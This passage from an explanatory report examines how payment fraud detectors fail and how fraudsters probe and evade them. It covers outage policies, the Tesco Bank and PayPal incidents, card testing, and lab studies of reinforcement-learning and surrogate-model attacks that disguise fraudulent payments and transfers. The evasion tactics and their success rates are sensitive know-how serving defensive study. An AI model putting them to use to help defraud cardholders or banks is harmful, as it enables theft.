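| Fail open | $9,500 | $950,000 | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Backup rule | $34,720 | $504,970 | $59,990 | $5,009,990 |
| Fail closed | $2,997,000 | $2,997,000 | $999,000 | $999,000 |

In a normal hour, the shop does best with no check, because the backup rule costs more in lost customers than it saves in fraud. The rule becomes worthwhile above about 630 frauds an hour. The bank should use the backup rule from the start and refuse everything during the attack.

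For the shop, failing closed is cheaper than failing open only when more than 24% of orders are fraudulent, the same break-even threshold as before. An attacker who notices the outage can push the share towards that level, but with 99,900 genuine orders in the hour, reaching it would take about 31,500 fraudulent ones. If attackers choose more expensive goods, so that each fraud costs the shop $815 instead of $95, about 3,700 fraudulent orders are enough to make failing closed cheaper.

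A firm can reduce the risk by accepting small unscored payments and refusing large ones. At a fraud rate of 0.1%, a bank that loses $10 for each good customer it blocks should refuse unscored transfers above $9,990. If it expects attackers to raise the rate to 1% during an outage, the limit falls to $990. The headphone shop can do even better by accepting all the orders and scoring them once the detector recovers, before the parcels leave. A seller of game credits can't do this because the customer receives the goods at once.

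An attacker might also cause the failure. Suppose a detector can handle 1,000 payments a second and a flood of requests raises the load to 1,200. The queue grows by 200 payments every second, so after ten seconds it holds 2,000 and a new payment waits two seconds for its turn, which is longer than Stripe's limit allows. From then on the detector still runs at full capacity, but all its answers arrive after the deadline, and a firm that fails open accepts every payment. The firm can prevent this by limiting how many requests it takes from one source and discarding requests whose deadline has passed.

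Such a failure can be hard for a company to notice. Stripe warns companies not to take successful payments as a sign that their system is working, because Autopilot may be approving payments during an error. It advises them to monitor the recorded reason for each decision, which shows a time-out even when the payment succeeded.

### When the card network decides

If the issuing bank cannot be reached, the card network can decide in its place, which is called stand-in processing. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), a request that the bank does not answer in time goes to Mastercard's stand-in service or to another provider the bank has chosen. The bank has to pay for any fraudulent transactions that the stand-in service approves.

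This gives the bank a reason to make its stand-in rules strict, but Mastercard limits how strict they can be. The bank must set its stand-in spending limits at or above Mastercard's defaults. The service also has to verify security codes from the card's chip or magnetic stripe, which helps against counterfeit cards but not against a thief who has the real one. If Mastercard detects fraud on a range of card numbers, it can decline some or all stand-in requests for that range.

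Mastercard also penalises a bank if more than 2% of its cash machine and Maestro debit card transactions fail for two consecutive months because the bank was unavailable, malfunctioning or late. The penalty is $15,000 for each of the first two violations and $20,000 for each later one. By the headphone shop's estimate, turning away 500 good customers would cost $15,000, so a long outage can cost far more than the penalty.

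According to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, the traditional stand-in rules treated all cards with the same opening digits alike, whatever the cardholder's history. Visa approved 67% of transactions under these rules, while banks approved 93% on average when they were available. If that gap applied to all 101 million transactions that Visa counted during outages each year, the rules caused about 26 million extra refusals a year.

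Some individual outages were much worse. On 15 February 2019, a large payment processor in Canada was unavailable for eight hours, and the stand-in rules declined all 600,000 transactions. A month earlier, a three-hour outage at a large Latin American bank had led to 200,000 declined transactions.

In October 2020 Visa introduced a neural network that predicts what a bank would have decided about a transaction when the bank's systems are down. The network has 2.9 million parameters and was trained on six months of transactions. During one European bank's outage, approvals rose by more than 30% for remote payments and 20% for in-person ones. Visa (2023) later reported an increase of up to 50%.

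More approvals help honest customers, but they don't show how well the model stops fraud. Visa says the model is not a fraud model, since banks decline most refused payments for reasons other than fraud, such as a low balance. The model agrees with the banks' decisions more than 95% of the time, but a system that approved every payment would agree about 93% of the time, because banks approve about that share of payments.

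Stand-in processing is still in regular use. Marqeta, a card processor, reported more stand-in decisions than usual on Visa's network on 20 October 2025 and declared the incident resolved on 30 October, according to IsDown's *STIPs on the Visa Network* (2025). Marqeta also has its own backup for such interruptions, called Commando Mode (*Keeping transactions moving*). Fraudsters can also read the public outage notices that help customers.

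### The PayPal outage of August 2025

One firm's failure can force others to decide on payments without knowing which are legitimate. In August 2025, German banks noticed millions of suspicious direct debits from PayPal, which uses direct debits to collect money from its users' bank accounts. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, without naming its sources, reported that the banks stopped PayPal payments worth more than €10 billion on 25 August. A banking source told Reuters that the total was between hundreds of millions and billions of euros, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*.

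*German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (The Paypers, 2025) reports that the newspaper attributed the incident to PayPal's own fraud filter, which it said had failed largely or entirely. PayPal acknowledged only a temporary service interruption that affected certain transactions. If the newspaper was right, PayPal in effect failed open, and the banks responded by failing closed.

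Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank and DZ Bank were among the banks that halted the PayPal debits, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*. Much of the harm fell on merchants with legitimate sales, who received their money late. The German savings banks said their customers noticed the disruption for several hours, as it-daily's *Payment transactions affected throughout Europe* reports.

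### Tesco Bank, November 2016

A detector can also fail to protect a bank even while running. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2018) reconstructs an attack on Tesco Bank's debit cards almost hour by hour.

At 2 a.m. on Saturday 5 November 2016, attackers submitted 579 fraudulent transactions. They had most likely used an algorithm to generate valid card numbers, which was easier because the bank had issued thousands of cards with consecutive numbers. Two hours later, the fraud system began texting customers about suspicious activity, and the bank learned of the attack when those customers phoned.

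Staff emailed the fraud strategy team at 8:25 a.m. instead of phoning the analyst on call, as the procedure required, and nobody read that inbox at weekends. When staff tried to declare a major incident that evening, the service desk refused because the problem did not involve IT. The duty list also had a wrong phone number for one of the managers. The analyst heard about the attack at around 11 p.m., 21 hours after it began. By then, fraudulent attempts had peaked at 46,000, and the bank's systems were blocking 74% of them.

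Most of the attempts came from Brazil and used an old form of contactless payment based on magnetic-stripe data. At 1:45 a.m. on Sunday the team introduced a rule to block them, but entered the currency code for the euro instead of the country code for Brazil. Nobody monitored the rule. When the team met at 7 a.m., the attempts were still increasing, and the team needed almost four more hours to find the mistake and rewrite the rule.

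Some fraud continued even then. Outside experts found that the bank had set up its fraud system by account rather than by card, so transactions on cards it had already replaced never reached it. This affected 19,240 cards. At 3:35 a.m. on Monday the bank blocked all online and contactless debit card payments, which stopped the fraud. It lifted the block after thirteen and a half hours and removed the last restrictions on Wednesday morning.

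The attackers took £2.26 million, and the bank's net loss was £700,000. The attack affected 8,261 of the bank's 131,000 current accounts. The bank held back most of the charges, so it debited only £1,830 from customers. However, many customers saw their balances fall, and 668 direct debits went unpaid. On the Sunday, the fraud line received 3,887 calls, compared with a forecast of 61, and 94% of callers gave up waiting. One 74-year-old customer who feared losing their life savings called 11 times.

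The FCA fined the bank £16.4 million, about 23 times its net loss. The FCA said the fine would have been almost £33.6 million without a discount for settling early and credit for the bank's response.

This was an operational failure, not an attack on a learned model. The bank's systems stopped almost 80% of the fraudulent transactions but did not check the replaced cards, and a model that was harder to fool would not have checked them either. Visa had warned the bank about this type of fraud a year earlier, and the bank had blocked such payments on its credit cards but not on its debit cards.

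### Provoking alarms until a firm loosens its controls

Attackers could also try to make a detector too troublesome to keep using. They might send many obviously suspicious orders that resemble those of an honest group, such as customers of one mobile network. As the detector learns from these orders or counts them as fraud, it starts to refuse the group's honest members. The firm then receives complaints and raises the threshold or switches off the rule, which lets the attackers' real frauds through.

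The headphone shop can tolerate few extra false positives. Its detector stops paying for itself at a false-positive rate of about 0.25%, or roughly 2,530 wrongly blocked customers per million payments. If the rate is normally 0.1%, attackers would need to provoke only about 1,530 more false positives per million payments to make the detector worse than having no detector. A bank with very costly frauds can tolerate many more false positives, but its investigators may run out of time before it reaches that limit.

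Tesco Bank switched off its automatic fraud alerts at 9 a.m. on the Sunday, while the attack was still under way, partly to relieve the call centre. The FCA does not say the attackers planned this, and the alerts concerned real fraud, so the case is an example of the effect of overload, not of a deliberate campaign of false alarms. Bank of America responded to overload in the opposite way, by automatically freezing accounts, so an attacker could not count on overload making a firm more lenient.

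The FCA found that Tesco Bank's system did not limit how many texts it sent or tell analysts when the number was unusually high. These findings suggest grouping similar alerts and sending one urgent message to the right person, which would make a system much harder to overwhelm.

### What resilience law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and payment firms since January 2025. It does not cover ordinary shops. Covered firms must plan how to keep their important systems running and restore them after a failure, and must test those plans at least once a year. They must report major incidents to their supervisor, usually within 24 hours of discovering them. They must also manage the risk that a technology supplier fails, which matters to a bank that buys its fraud scores from another company. Some firms, chosen by supervisors, must undergo a simulated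 attack on their live systems at least every three years.

DORA lets firms decide whether a payment system should fail open or closed. UK regulators addressed the conflict more explicitly in a 2018 discussion paper. According to the FCA's summary, they wanted firms to be able to continue their services during an incident and to prevent an increase in fraud while it lasts. Failing open exposes a bank to more fraud and failing closed stops the service, so a bank that wants to meet both aims needs backup rules that work without its main detector.

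## Probing a detector with trial payments

Adaptive attackers have to find out what a detector accepts before they can exploit it. The most direct way is to submit a payment and see what happens. Each attempt gives them very little information and puts a card at risk.

### What a fraudster learns from one payment

Suppose a fraudster uses a stolen card to order the $100 headphones. If the order goes through, the fraudster learns that the card is active, that it has at least $100 available, and that the fraud checks at the shop and the bank both let this payment pass. A refusal is harder to interpret if the shop gives no reason. The detector may have flagged the order, the cardholder may have cancelled the card or run out of money, or the fraudster may have the wrong security code.

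A fraudster could quickly learn a very simple detector's rule just by seeing which payments are accepted or refused. Suppose a shop refused every order above a secret limit between $0 and $1,024 and checked nothing else. A fraudster who always tried the middle of the remaining range would find the limit to within a dollar in ten attempts. In practice, a limit found with one card may not apply to the next. About half of the ten attempts would also be refused, and the bank might block a card after each refusal.

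Because stolen cards are limited, a fraudster has to choose between using them to test new types of order and using them on types that already work. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off. Suppose a fraudster has 100 stolen cards, each good for one attempt. A familiar type of order succeeds 40% of the time. There is a 25% chance that a new type would succeed 80% of the time, but otherwise it would succeed only 10% of the time. The new type's chance of success on a single card is therefore 27.5% (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%), so a fraudster with only one card would do better with the familiar type.

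A fraudster with 100 cards can gain by trying the new type on five of them and switching to it if at least three orders succeed. The trial loses about 0.6 of a success on average, but the expected total of successful frauds rises from 40 to about 48. With fewer than 12 cards, the trial loses more than it is likely to gain. The same holds for a fraudster with thousands of cards if the firm changes its detector so often that what the fraudster learns is useless after ten attempts. A firm can therefore discourage probing by blocking cards sooner or updating its model more often, even if the model is no harder to fool.

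### Card testing

Fraudsters also make small trial payments to find out which stolen cards still work, a practice called card testing. Someone who buys a list of card details doesn't know how many of the cards have expired or been cancelled by their owners, so they can't be sure what the list is worth. According to Stripe, the tester's program tries to make a small payment with each card or save it on a website as a payment method. The tester can then sell the working cards to other criminals, who use them for larger purchases or to make counterfeits.

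Some testers start without a card's full details and guess the rest. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) calls this enumeration, which it defines as automated testing through online payments to work out a card's full number, security code or expiry date. The Tesco Bank attackers most likely used a similar method, generating the bank's card numbers with an algorithm. The Paypers cites a card-industry figure of $1.1 billion a year in fraud losses from enumeration, equal to about 3% of worldwide card fraud in 2024.

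Shops pay network fees on every test payment, and they face more fees and paperwork if the cardholder disputes the charge, however small. Too many disputes can put a shop in a card network's programme for high-risk businesses, which charges more for processing. Stripe warns that card testing can bankrupt a small merchant in a few hours. If a test cost the shop 10 cents on average (an invented figure), a million tests would cost it $100,000.

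Under the break-even rule, the headphone shop should refuse a suspected test only when it is 99.7% sure, because wrongly refusing a customer costs $30 and only 10 cents is at stake. A shop can be that sure during a crude attack. If it normally takes 300 one-dollar payments an hour and then receives 300,000 in one hour, each one has a 99.9% chance of being a test. A tester who sends only a few payments to each shop is much harder to stop under this rule.

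The shop's calculation also leaves out the larger thefts that follow, because other shops and banks pay for most of them. Payment processors and card networks see the tests across many businesses and have more reason to stop them. A test can also help them by revealing which cards criminals have. Visa (2025) describes a service that identifies accounts compromised through testing and alerts the issuing banks before criminals profit from them. A card that passed its test may therefore be worthless by the time someone buys it.

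### How processors and testers have adapted

Stripe recorded a surge of card testing between February and August 2022. At the peak, Radar blocked more than 20 million attempts a day, and the company said attempts had increased more than a hundredfold since 2019. Its engineers sped up the flow of data into Radar so they could launch an improved model within an hour instead of a day or two. They also added dozens of rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a short period, and built a model specifically to detect card testing.

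Training that model was difficult because card networks don't label payments as card tests, so Stripe had to develop its own labelling method. Stripe reports that the changes halved the number of card-testing attacks that got through, without increasing the rate at which Radar mistook legitimate payments for fraud. These figures depend on Stripe's labels. If the labelling method overlooks some kind of card test, tests of that kind that get past Radar aren't counted.

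WhiteSight explains that testers also took advantage of large merchants, where thousands of small charges can go unnoticed among ordinary payments. A thousand tests in an hour would be obvious at a shop that normally takes 100 payments an hour, but would add only 0.1% to the traffic of one that takes a million. Stripe said in 2025 that its earlier models had cut card testing by 80% over two years. It then introduced its Payments Foundation Model, a single large model trained on tens of billions of transactions.

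Stripe's new model assesses each payment using the recent activity of the buyer, card, device and merchant, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. Stripe hadn't known whether methods developed for language would work on payments. Gautam Kedia, who leads its applied machine learning, told The Stack that payments have a sequence and structure, as language does, but have fewer distinct elements and offer less context.

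Stripe's older models detected 59% of card-testing attacks on its largest users, and its new model detected 97%. Stripe advertises this as a 64% improvement, which is the relative increase (97 / 59 = 1.64). The share of attacks missed changed proportionally more, falling from 41% to 3%.

In a hypothetical example, a tester has 1,000 stolen cards, half of them still active, and the bank refuses every dead card. The example applies the detection rates to individual tests, although Stripe measured them for attacks. At a 59% detection rate, the tester would confirm 205 working cards. Of the 795 refused cards, 37% would be active, so a refusal would be a reasonable sign that a card is dead. At 97%, the tester would confirm only 15 working cards. About 49% of the refused cards would be active, almost the same share as in the original list, so the refusals would be nearly useless.

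The rise from 59% to 97% is in recall, which doesn't count the honest customers a model turns away. If the new model wrongly refused an extra 0.1% of a merchant's one million genuine daily payments, it would block another 1,000 genuine payments a day. In May 2026, Stripe said that a later product, fraud models customised for individual businesses, was catching at least 15% more fraud for early adopters with no increase in false positives. That figure covers fraud in general, and businesses that volunteer early may have the most to gain.

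Visa has built a comparable model. *TREASURE* (2025) reports that the model performed 111% better at detecting abnormal behaviour than the models in use. This company result is not specific to card testing either. If the measure is recall, the older models caught at most about 47% of cases, because a 111% increase on any higher rate would exceed 100%.

Visa's figures for enumeration show more attacks but smaller losses. Its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) reports that in the second half of 2025 it blocked 13% more unique attacks, and losses fell by 16% from a year earlier. For the first half of 2026, Visa (2026) reported that enumeration volume rose 35% from a year earlier while losses fell 21.4%. Losses relative to volume therefore fell by about 42% (1 − 0.786 / 1.35). Visa attributes the improvement to its Risk Operations Center, which blocked three times as many enumeration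 transactions as in the previous six months.

Better blocking is a plausible reason for the fall in the ratio, but the ratio would also fall if testers made more low-quality guesses. Some losses may come later, because criminals can wait to use a card after testing it. Visa sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

Some attackers stop probing when they meet stronger controls. Visa's spring report describes a shift towards less protected targets, such as outside suppliers and customers who can be persuaded to authorise a payment themselves. Others use AI agents to test payment controls and change tactics in real time as the defences respond, according to a Visa finding cited in *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. In Visa's view, AI has made existing kinds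 of attack faster and larger but has not created entirely new ones.

### Learning which payments a detector accepts

Lunghi and colleagues tested in the laboratory how well a fraudster could learn a detector's weaknesses from approvals and refusals alone, which none of these reports shows. Their attack, FRAUD-RLA, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward.

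In each round, the program receives a new stolen card. It has access to the known features (x_k) but not the hidden ones (x_u), and it sets the controllable ones (x_c). The detector then checks the complete payment with a set of rules and a trained model, and accepts it only if it passes both. The program receives a reward of 1 for an accepted fraud and 0 for a refused one.

The program's policy is a probability distribution over the controllable features, given the known ones. The program draws a payment from this distribution, observes the result and gradually makes successful choices more likely. It also learns which combinations of values succeed, since a large amount may be normal in a luxury shop but suspicious elsewhere. The reward is the same for a $1 fraud as for a $1,000 fraud, so the program learns to get payments accepted regardless of the amount.

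The researchers averaged the success rate over all attempts, starting with the first. An attack that failed thousands of times before finding a perfect method would therefore score badly, and it would also be expensive for a fraudster who had to buy the cards.

FRAUD-RLA was compared with imitation attacks, which fit a statistical distribution to a sample of genuine payments and draw from it the values of the features a fraudster can control. A sample of 1,000 payments worked about as well as the full training set. FRAUD-RLA needs no such sample, so a fraudster could start with less data.

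The main experiment used a simulator in which customers make payments at terminals and some payments are fraudulent. The attacks targeted a random forest and a neural network. Without an attack, the forest caught 82% of frauds and the network 81%. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first when the attacker could set every feature and then when the attacker could neither see nor control the card's and terminal's histories.

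| Target | Features the attacker can set | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | All except the histories | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | All | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | All except the histories | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

When the program controlled every feature, it learned slowly against the forest. On average, 15% of its first 300 attempts succeeded, lower than the 18% of ordinary frauds that the forest missed. Judging from the averages, it succeeded in about 88% of attempts from the 1,001st to the 4,000th, slightly above the rate for the best imitation. But because of its early failures, it completed about 440 fewer frauds over all 4,000 attempts than imitation would have.

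The rows without the histories are closer to a real theft. In these, after 4,000 attempts against the forest, the program had succeeded only 28% of the time, barely more than imitation. The neural network let through about 240 of the first 300 frauds. A firm that compared the two models only on ordinary past frauds would have found them equally good.

The researchers note that earlier work also found random forests more robust than neural networks, but the experiment doesn't show why. One possibility is that the forest relied heavily on the histories, while in the network a well-chosen amount and other details could outweigh a suspicious history. The network was easier to beat when the attacker controlled fewer features (97% of the time, against 89% with more), perhaps because the attacker's program then had fewer choices to learn.

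The second dataset contained about 250,000 real card payments made by Europeans in September 2013. When the program could see but not change a quarter of the features, and half were hidden from it, its success rate against the neural network averaged 96% over 4,000 attempts, compared with 26% for imitation. Against the forest, the program averaged 64% and imitation 34%, so the forest was less reliable here than in the simulation.

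These payments were real, but the attacker's control over them was unrealistic. In the published data, most of the original features are replaced with mathematical mixtures to hide them, and the researchers chose at random which features the attacker could set. A fraudster can change the amount of a payment but cannot directly change a mixture of the amount, the time and the cardholder's history.

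The third dataset was artificial and came in three versions of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, with a quarter of the features fixed and half hidden, the program fooled the network 96% of the time and the forest 3% of the time. Imitation sometimes worked much better than learning. In the intermediate version, when the attacker controlled every feature, imitation fooled the forest every time and the program fooled it 53% of the time.

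### How much of this would carry over to a real firm

The detectors in these experiments were much stricter than most firms could tolerate. The researchers balanced the data so that half the payments were fraudulent, which they say does not directly affect how FRAUD-RLA learns but does affect what the detector's results mean. On the simulated data, the forest had a recall of 82% and a precision of 95%, so it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. If only one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, it would flag about 50 genuine payments for every fraud it caught. The headphone shop, which breaks even at a false-positive rate of about 0.25%, would have to raise the threshold considerably, and more frauds would get through even before the attacker had learned anything.

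The detector's rules were also strict, rejecting any payment with a value among the most extreme 10% for its feature. With just five independent features, such a rule would reject 41% of genuine payments (1 − 0.9⁵).

Other simplifications helped the attacker. The program received an immediate and accurate answer to every attempt, whereas a real refusal might only mean that the card no longer worked. It could use up its budget of attempts quickly without the pace raising an alarm. The experiments also left out categorical features, such as the type of merchant, which would need a different method of choosing values. For these reasons, the researchers say, FRAUD-RLA is not ready for use against a live system.

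The target detector also never changed. If a firm updates its model every hour, a program that needs 4,000 attempts would have to make more than one a second to finish before the next update. But the new version will detect the attack only if the training data already include it with the right label, and most chargebacks take weeks to arrive. Against the neural network, the program also did most of its learning within the first 300 attempts, which leaves the firm much less time to react.

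The attacker also needs a supply of stolen cards. If each card cost $10 (an invented price) and worked only once, 4,000 attempts would cost $40,000. The attacker would complete 3,880 frauds against the simulated network without the histories, at a cost of about $10 each, and 1,120 against the forest, at about $36 each. The attack could still be profitable against the forest, but the attacker would have to steal more than $36 per successful fraud on average, and larger amounts may be harder to get past a detector.

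A few thousand attempts is a small number for card testing, so a large criminal group might well have enough cards. Visa found more than 13 times as many stolen card details from data breaches in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, according to The New Statesman. A method that maximises the number of accepted payments regardless of value might also be most useful to card testers, who need only a $1 approval. It is unknown whether any group already uses reinforcement learning this way.

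Lunghi and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, which found that most fraudsters seem not to take the cardholder's behaviour into account before their first fraud with a newly stolen card. This supports the assumption that fraudsters usually can't see the card's history. They can still learn which kinds of payment succeed from one card to the next, even if they know nothing about each cardholder. A few fraudsters infect a victim's device with malware that lets them see past transactions.

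## Imitating the account holder to pass a bank's detector

A thief who logs in to a victim's online bank account can read the payment history, which a card thief normally can't see, and try to make fraudulent transfers resemble the customer's own. But the money has to go to an account the thief can empty, which the customer has almost certainly never paid before. The thief can choose only the amount and time of each transfer, and the bank's detector compares both with the customer's activity over the previous days and weeks.

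### How one transfer changes several features

Suppose a customer made five transfers in May: €700 on the 3rd, €60 on the 9th, €120 on the 14th, €40 on the 22nd and €80 on the 28th. At noon on 30 May, a thief wants to send €500 to a new recipient. The thief can send the money immediately, split it into five transfers of €100 on the same day, or wait a week and send it then. The table shows some of the detector's aggregated features before the theft and after each option. The last column assumes that the customer sends nothing during that week.

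| Feature | Before the theft | €500 at once | Five transfers of €100 | €500 a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the latest transfer | €80 | €500 | €100 | €500 |
| Transfers in the last day | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Transfers in the last 7 days | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Average over 7 days | €80 | €290 | €97 | €500 |
| Total over 30 days | €1,000 | €1,500 | €1,500 | €800 |
| Average over 30 days | €200 | €250 | €150 | €160 |

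Splitting the money keeps each amount ordinary, but several transfers in one day would be unusual for this customer, who has never sent more than one. Waiting a week moves the €700 transfer out of the 30-day window, so the monthly total ends up lower than before the theft. But it also moves the €80 transfer out of the seven-day window, so the stolen €500 alone sets that week's average.

Each transfer also affects how the detector scores later ones. A €500 theft on 30 May counts towards the 30-day total until 29 June, and any second theft before then adds to it. The customer's own payments change the same features, so the thief has to keep watching the account.

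### Six detectors and a surrogate model

Carminati and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, tested in 2020 how well such a thief could evade fraud detectors. They used two sets of real transfers from one banking group. The older set had 548,833 transfers by 53,243 customers in 2012 and 2013, and the newer had 470,801 by 58,481 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. Neither set contained known frauds, so the researchers worked with bank staff to create some, equal to about 1% of transfers. Some imitated a thief using stolen login details on another device, and others imitated malware that hijacks the victim's own session. The researchers trained the detectors on the newer data up to January and set the simulated attacks in February.

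The attacker first trained a surrogate model, a random forest, on bank data. For each transfer, the attacker's program tried different submission times, used the victim's history to calculate the resulting features and ran the surrogate on them. It submitted only transfers that the surrogate classed as genuine. In most of the tests, the attacker needed one month of the victim's history, typically 11 transfers.

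The researchers gave the attacker four levels of knowledge:

- The black-box attacker had only the older data and had to guess which features the bank used.
- Another attacker knew equally little about the detector but had the bank's own training data.
- The gray-box attacker had the older data and knew how the bank computed its features.
- The white-box attacker had an exact copy of the detector.

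The attacker also followed one of three plans: 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 victims, 10 of €10,000 from each of 160, or 5 of €15,000 from each of 320. Each plan came to 1,600 transfers, although the black-box attacker's surrogate rejected 30% to 50% of them.

Four of the six targeted detectors were standard models: a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the last) and logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability). The fifth used active learning, combining a search for unusual transfers with a forest trained on analysts' feedback.

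The sixth detector was BankSealer, which the group had developed and its partner bank was using. *BankSealer*, by Carminati, Caron and colleagues, describes a system that ranks transfers by how far each departs from the customer's habits, for analysts to investigate. In the test, every detector flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, because the bank's staff could check about that many.

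### What passed

The table gives the results for the black-box attacker. The second column shows how many of the undisguised synthetic frauds each detector missed in an earlier check. A theft counts as detected if the bank flags at least one transfer from that victim. The three figures in a cell are for the plans with 20, 10 and 5 transfers per victim.

| Detector | Undisguised frauds missed | Disguised frauds that passed | Thefts detected |
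|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 63%, 60%, 62% | 93%, 84%, 68% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85%, 89%, 88% | 44%, 27%, 22% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80%, 84%, 87% | 69%, 49%, 26% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 100%, 99%, 98% | 0%, 1%, 5% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54%, 71%, 84% | 100%, 83%, 36% |
| BankSealer | 89% | 95%, 81%, 75% | 6%, 20%, 26% |

The random forest and XGBoost caught undisguised frauds almost equally well, but XGBoost missed many more disguised ones. As in the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, a test on ordinary frauds would not have revealed this difference. The random forest resisted the attack relatively well even though the attacker's surrogate was also a random forest, which one might expect to make it the easiest target.

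BankSealer missed 89% of the frauds even when they were undisguised, so the disguise was not the main reason it did badly. Carminati and colleagues had earlier reported detection rates of up to 98% for the same system. In the 2020 test they kept the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted foreign connections, but the simulated attackers connected from within the country. The result therefore reflects the settings as much as the design. Carminati co-founded a company called BankSealer, according to HITB's *Michele Carminati*, a security conference speaker profile, so the researchers had no obvious reason to make the system look bad.

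More knowledge helped the attacker surprisingly little, except against the active-learning detector. When the attacker had the bank's training data, 57% to 59% of frauds passed the forest, slightly fewer than without it. When the attacker knew the features, 52% to 65% passed. Under the ten-transfer plan, the active-learning detector caught 83% of the black-box attacker's thefts but only 49% of the gray-box attacker's.

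The white-box attacker's frauds always passed, because this attacker could run the bank's own model in advance and discard every transfer it would flag. This meant discarding more transfers than the black-box attacker did. Under the five-transfer plan, the white-box attacker submitted only 32% of the planned transfers against the forest and took €7.7 million, while the black-box attacker submitted 70% and took €8.1 million. With 20 smaller transfers per victim, however, the white-box attacker took more, €1.58 million compared with €0.65 million.

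Carminati and colleagues also tried three methods from image recognition that use a model's gradient (how its output responds to small changes in each input). For this test, they let the attacker set the aggregated features directly. Two of the methods fooled a neural network at least 98% of the time, but only 16% of the resulting frauds also fooled a random forest. In *AdvBench*, a later thesis from the same university, Biarese likewise found that attackers using gradient methods stole far less money unless they knew everything about the detector.

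### Why the bank still detected most thefts

Under the plan with 20 transfers per victim, 63% of the black-box attacker's fraudulent transfers passed the random forest, yet the forest detected 93% of the thefts, because a theft goes undetected only if every transfer passes. The surrogate allowed about 12 of the 20 transfers on average. If each of those had an independent 63% chance of passing the forest, all 12 would pass only 0.4% of the time (0.63¹²). In the simulation, 7% of thefts went undetected, so a transfer's chance of passing was probably much higher with some victims than with others.

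With five larger transfers per victim, the surrogate allowed about 3.5 of them, and the share of thefts that the forest detected fell to 68%. Splitting up a theft therefore has limited benefit. Each small transfer is less likely to justify an investigation, but it gives the bank another chance to notice the theft.

The 63% figure is also less alarming than it looks, because it is the average of the victims' individual rates, not the share of all transfers that passed. Suppose a thief submits two transfers from one account and both pass, then 18 from another and five pass. The average of the two rates is 64%, but only seven of the 20 transfers passed, or 35%.

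Against the forest, the study's attacker stole €650,507 with the 20-transfer plan, equal to about 260 of the roughly 936 transfers of €2,500 submitted. By this count, only 28% of submitted frauds passed, compared with 34% for the ten-transfer plan and 48% for the five-transfer plan. The average loss under the 20-transfer plan was about €8,100 per victim, far below the €50,000 the attacker wanted.

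### What a bank can recover after an alert

How much money an alert saves depends on when it comes and how quickly the bank acts. Suppose a thief submits 12 transfers of €2,500 and the detector flags nine of them. If the bank stops those nine but leaves the account open, it loses €7,500 on the other three. If it freezes the account at the first alert, and the flagged and unflagged transfers come in random order, an average of 0.3 unflagged transfers go through before the freeze, for an average loss of €750.

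If analysts read the alerts the next morning, all 12 transfers may have gone through, including the flagged ones. The study's totals don't show which of these cases is typical. They exclude every flagged transfer, as if the bank had stopped it in time, but include unflagged transfers that a prompt freeze would have prevented. Freezing accounts at every alert would also lock out honest customers.

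Stolen money is hard to recover once it has been transferred. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues), a later study by the same group on how undetected frauds corrupt retraining, cites an older survey of financial institutions. They estimated that they recovered less than 25% of their fraud losses. At that rate, a bank that refunded the victim would recover at most about €2,000 of the average €8,100 and bear the remaining loss of at least about €6,100 itself. Instant transfers may have made recovery harder since that survey.

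Carminati and colleagues argue that the risk of detection, followed by prosecution, makes the attack unattractive. A thief using the five-transfer plan against the forest had about a 32% chance of completing a theft unnoticed. But an alert reveals the account that received the money, which usually belongs to a money mule, someone who receives and passes on stolen funds for others, so the thief may remain unknown. The alert is still useful beyond the first victim, because the bank can look for other customers' transfers to the same account.

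### How realistic the attack is

The attacker needs access to the victim's account, a month of its history and a large set of bank data to train the surrogate. Malware on the victim's device can provide the first two. Lunghi and colleagues regard such access as rare in card fraud. It is more plausible for bank accounts, because a thief who phishes a customer's login details and one-time code can read the history on the bank's website. Sending 20 transfers may require many more codes, which are easier to get with malware that intercepts them.

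Carminati and colleagues consider the training data the hardest part of the attack to obtain, since banks rarely release any. Their black-box attacker had more than half a million transfers from the bank under attack. An attacker with data from another bank might do worse, but the researchers had no data from a second bank to test this.

Other features of the simulation also favoured the attacker. Real banks have more training data and can retrain their models regularly. About one transfer in 100 was fraudulent, so the frauds alone could fill the 1% alert budget. If the rate were one in 1,000, the bank could check ten transfers for every fraud and might catch a larger share. The attacker also planned to steal €50,000 to €100,000 from each randomly chosen victim, more than many customers have, so the amounts stolen are better for comparing detectors than for predicting losses.

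The main bias in the other direction is that the researchers excluded customers with fewer than five transfers, whose habits are harder for a bank to learn. It is also unclear how well results from 2012 to 2015 describe today's customers and detectors.

There is little evidence that criminals imitate account holders this carefully. In 2018 the Milan group knew of no banking malware that did so, though it expected some to appear once advanced detectors became common enough to justify the effort. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), a paper on a payment company's fraud model, documents a related practice called account nurturing, in which a fraudster builds up a false history of routine-looking activity before misusing an account, rather than copying a real history.

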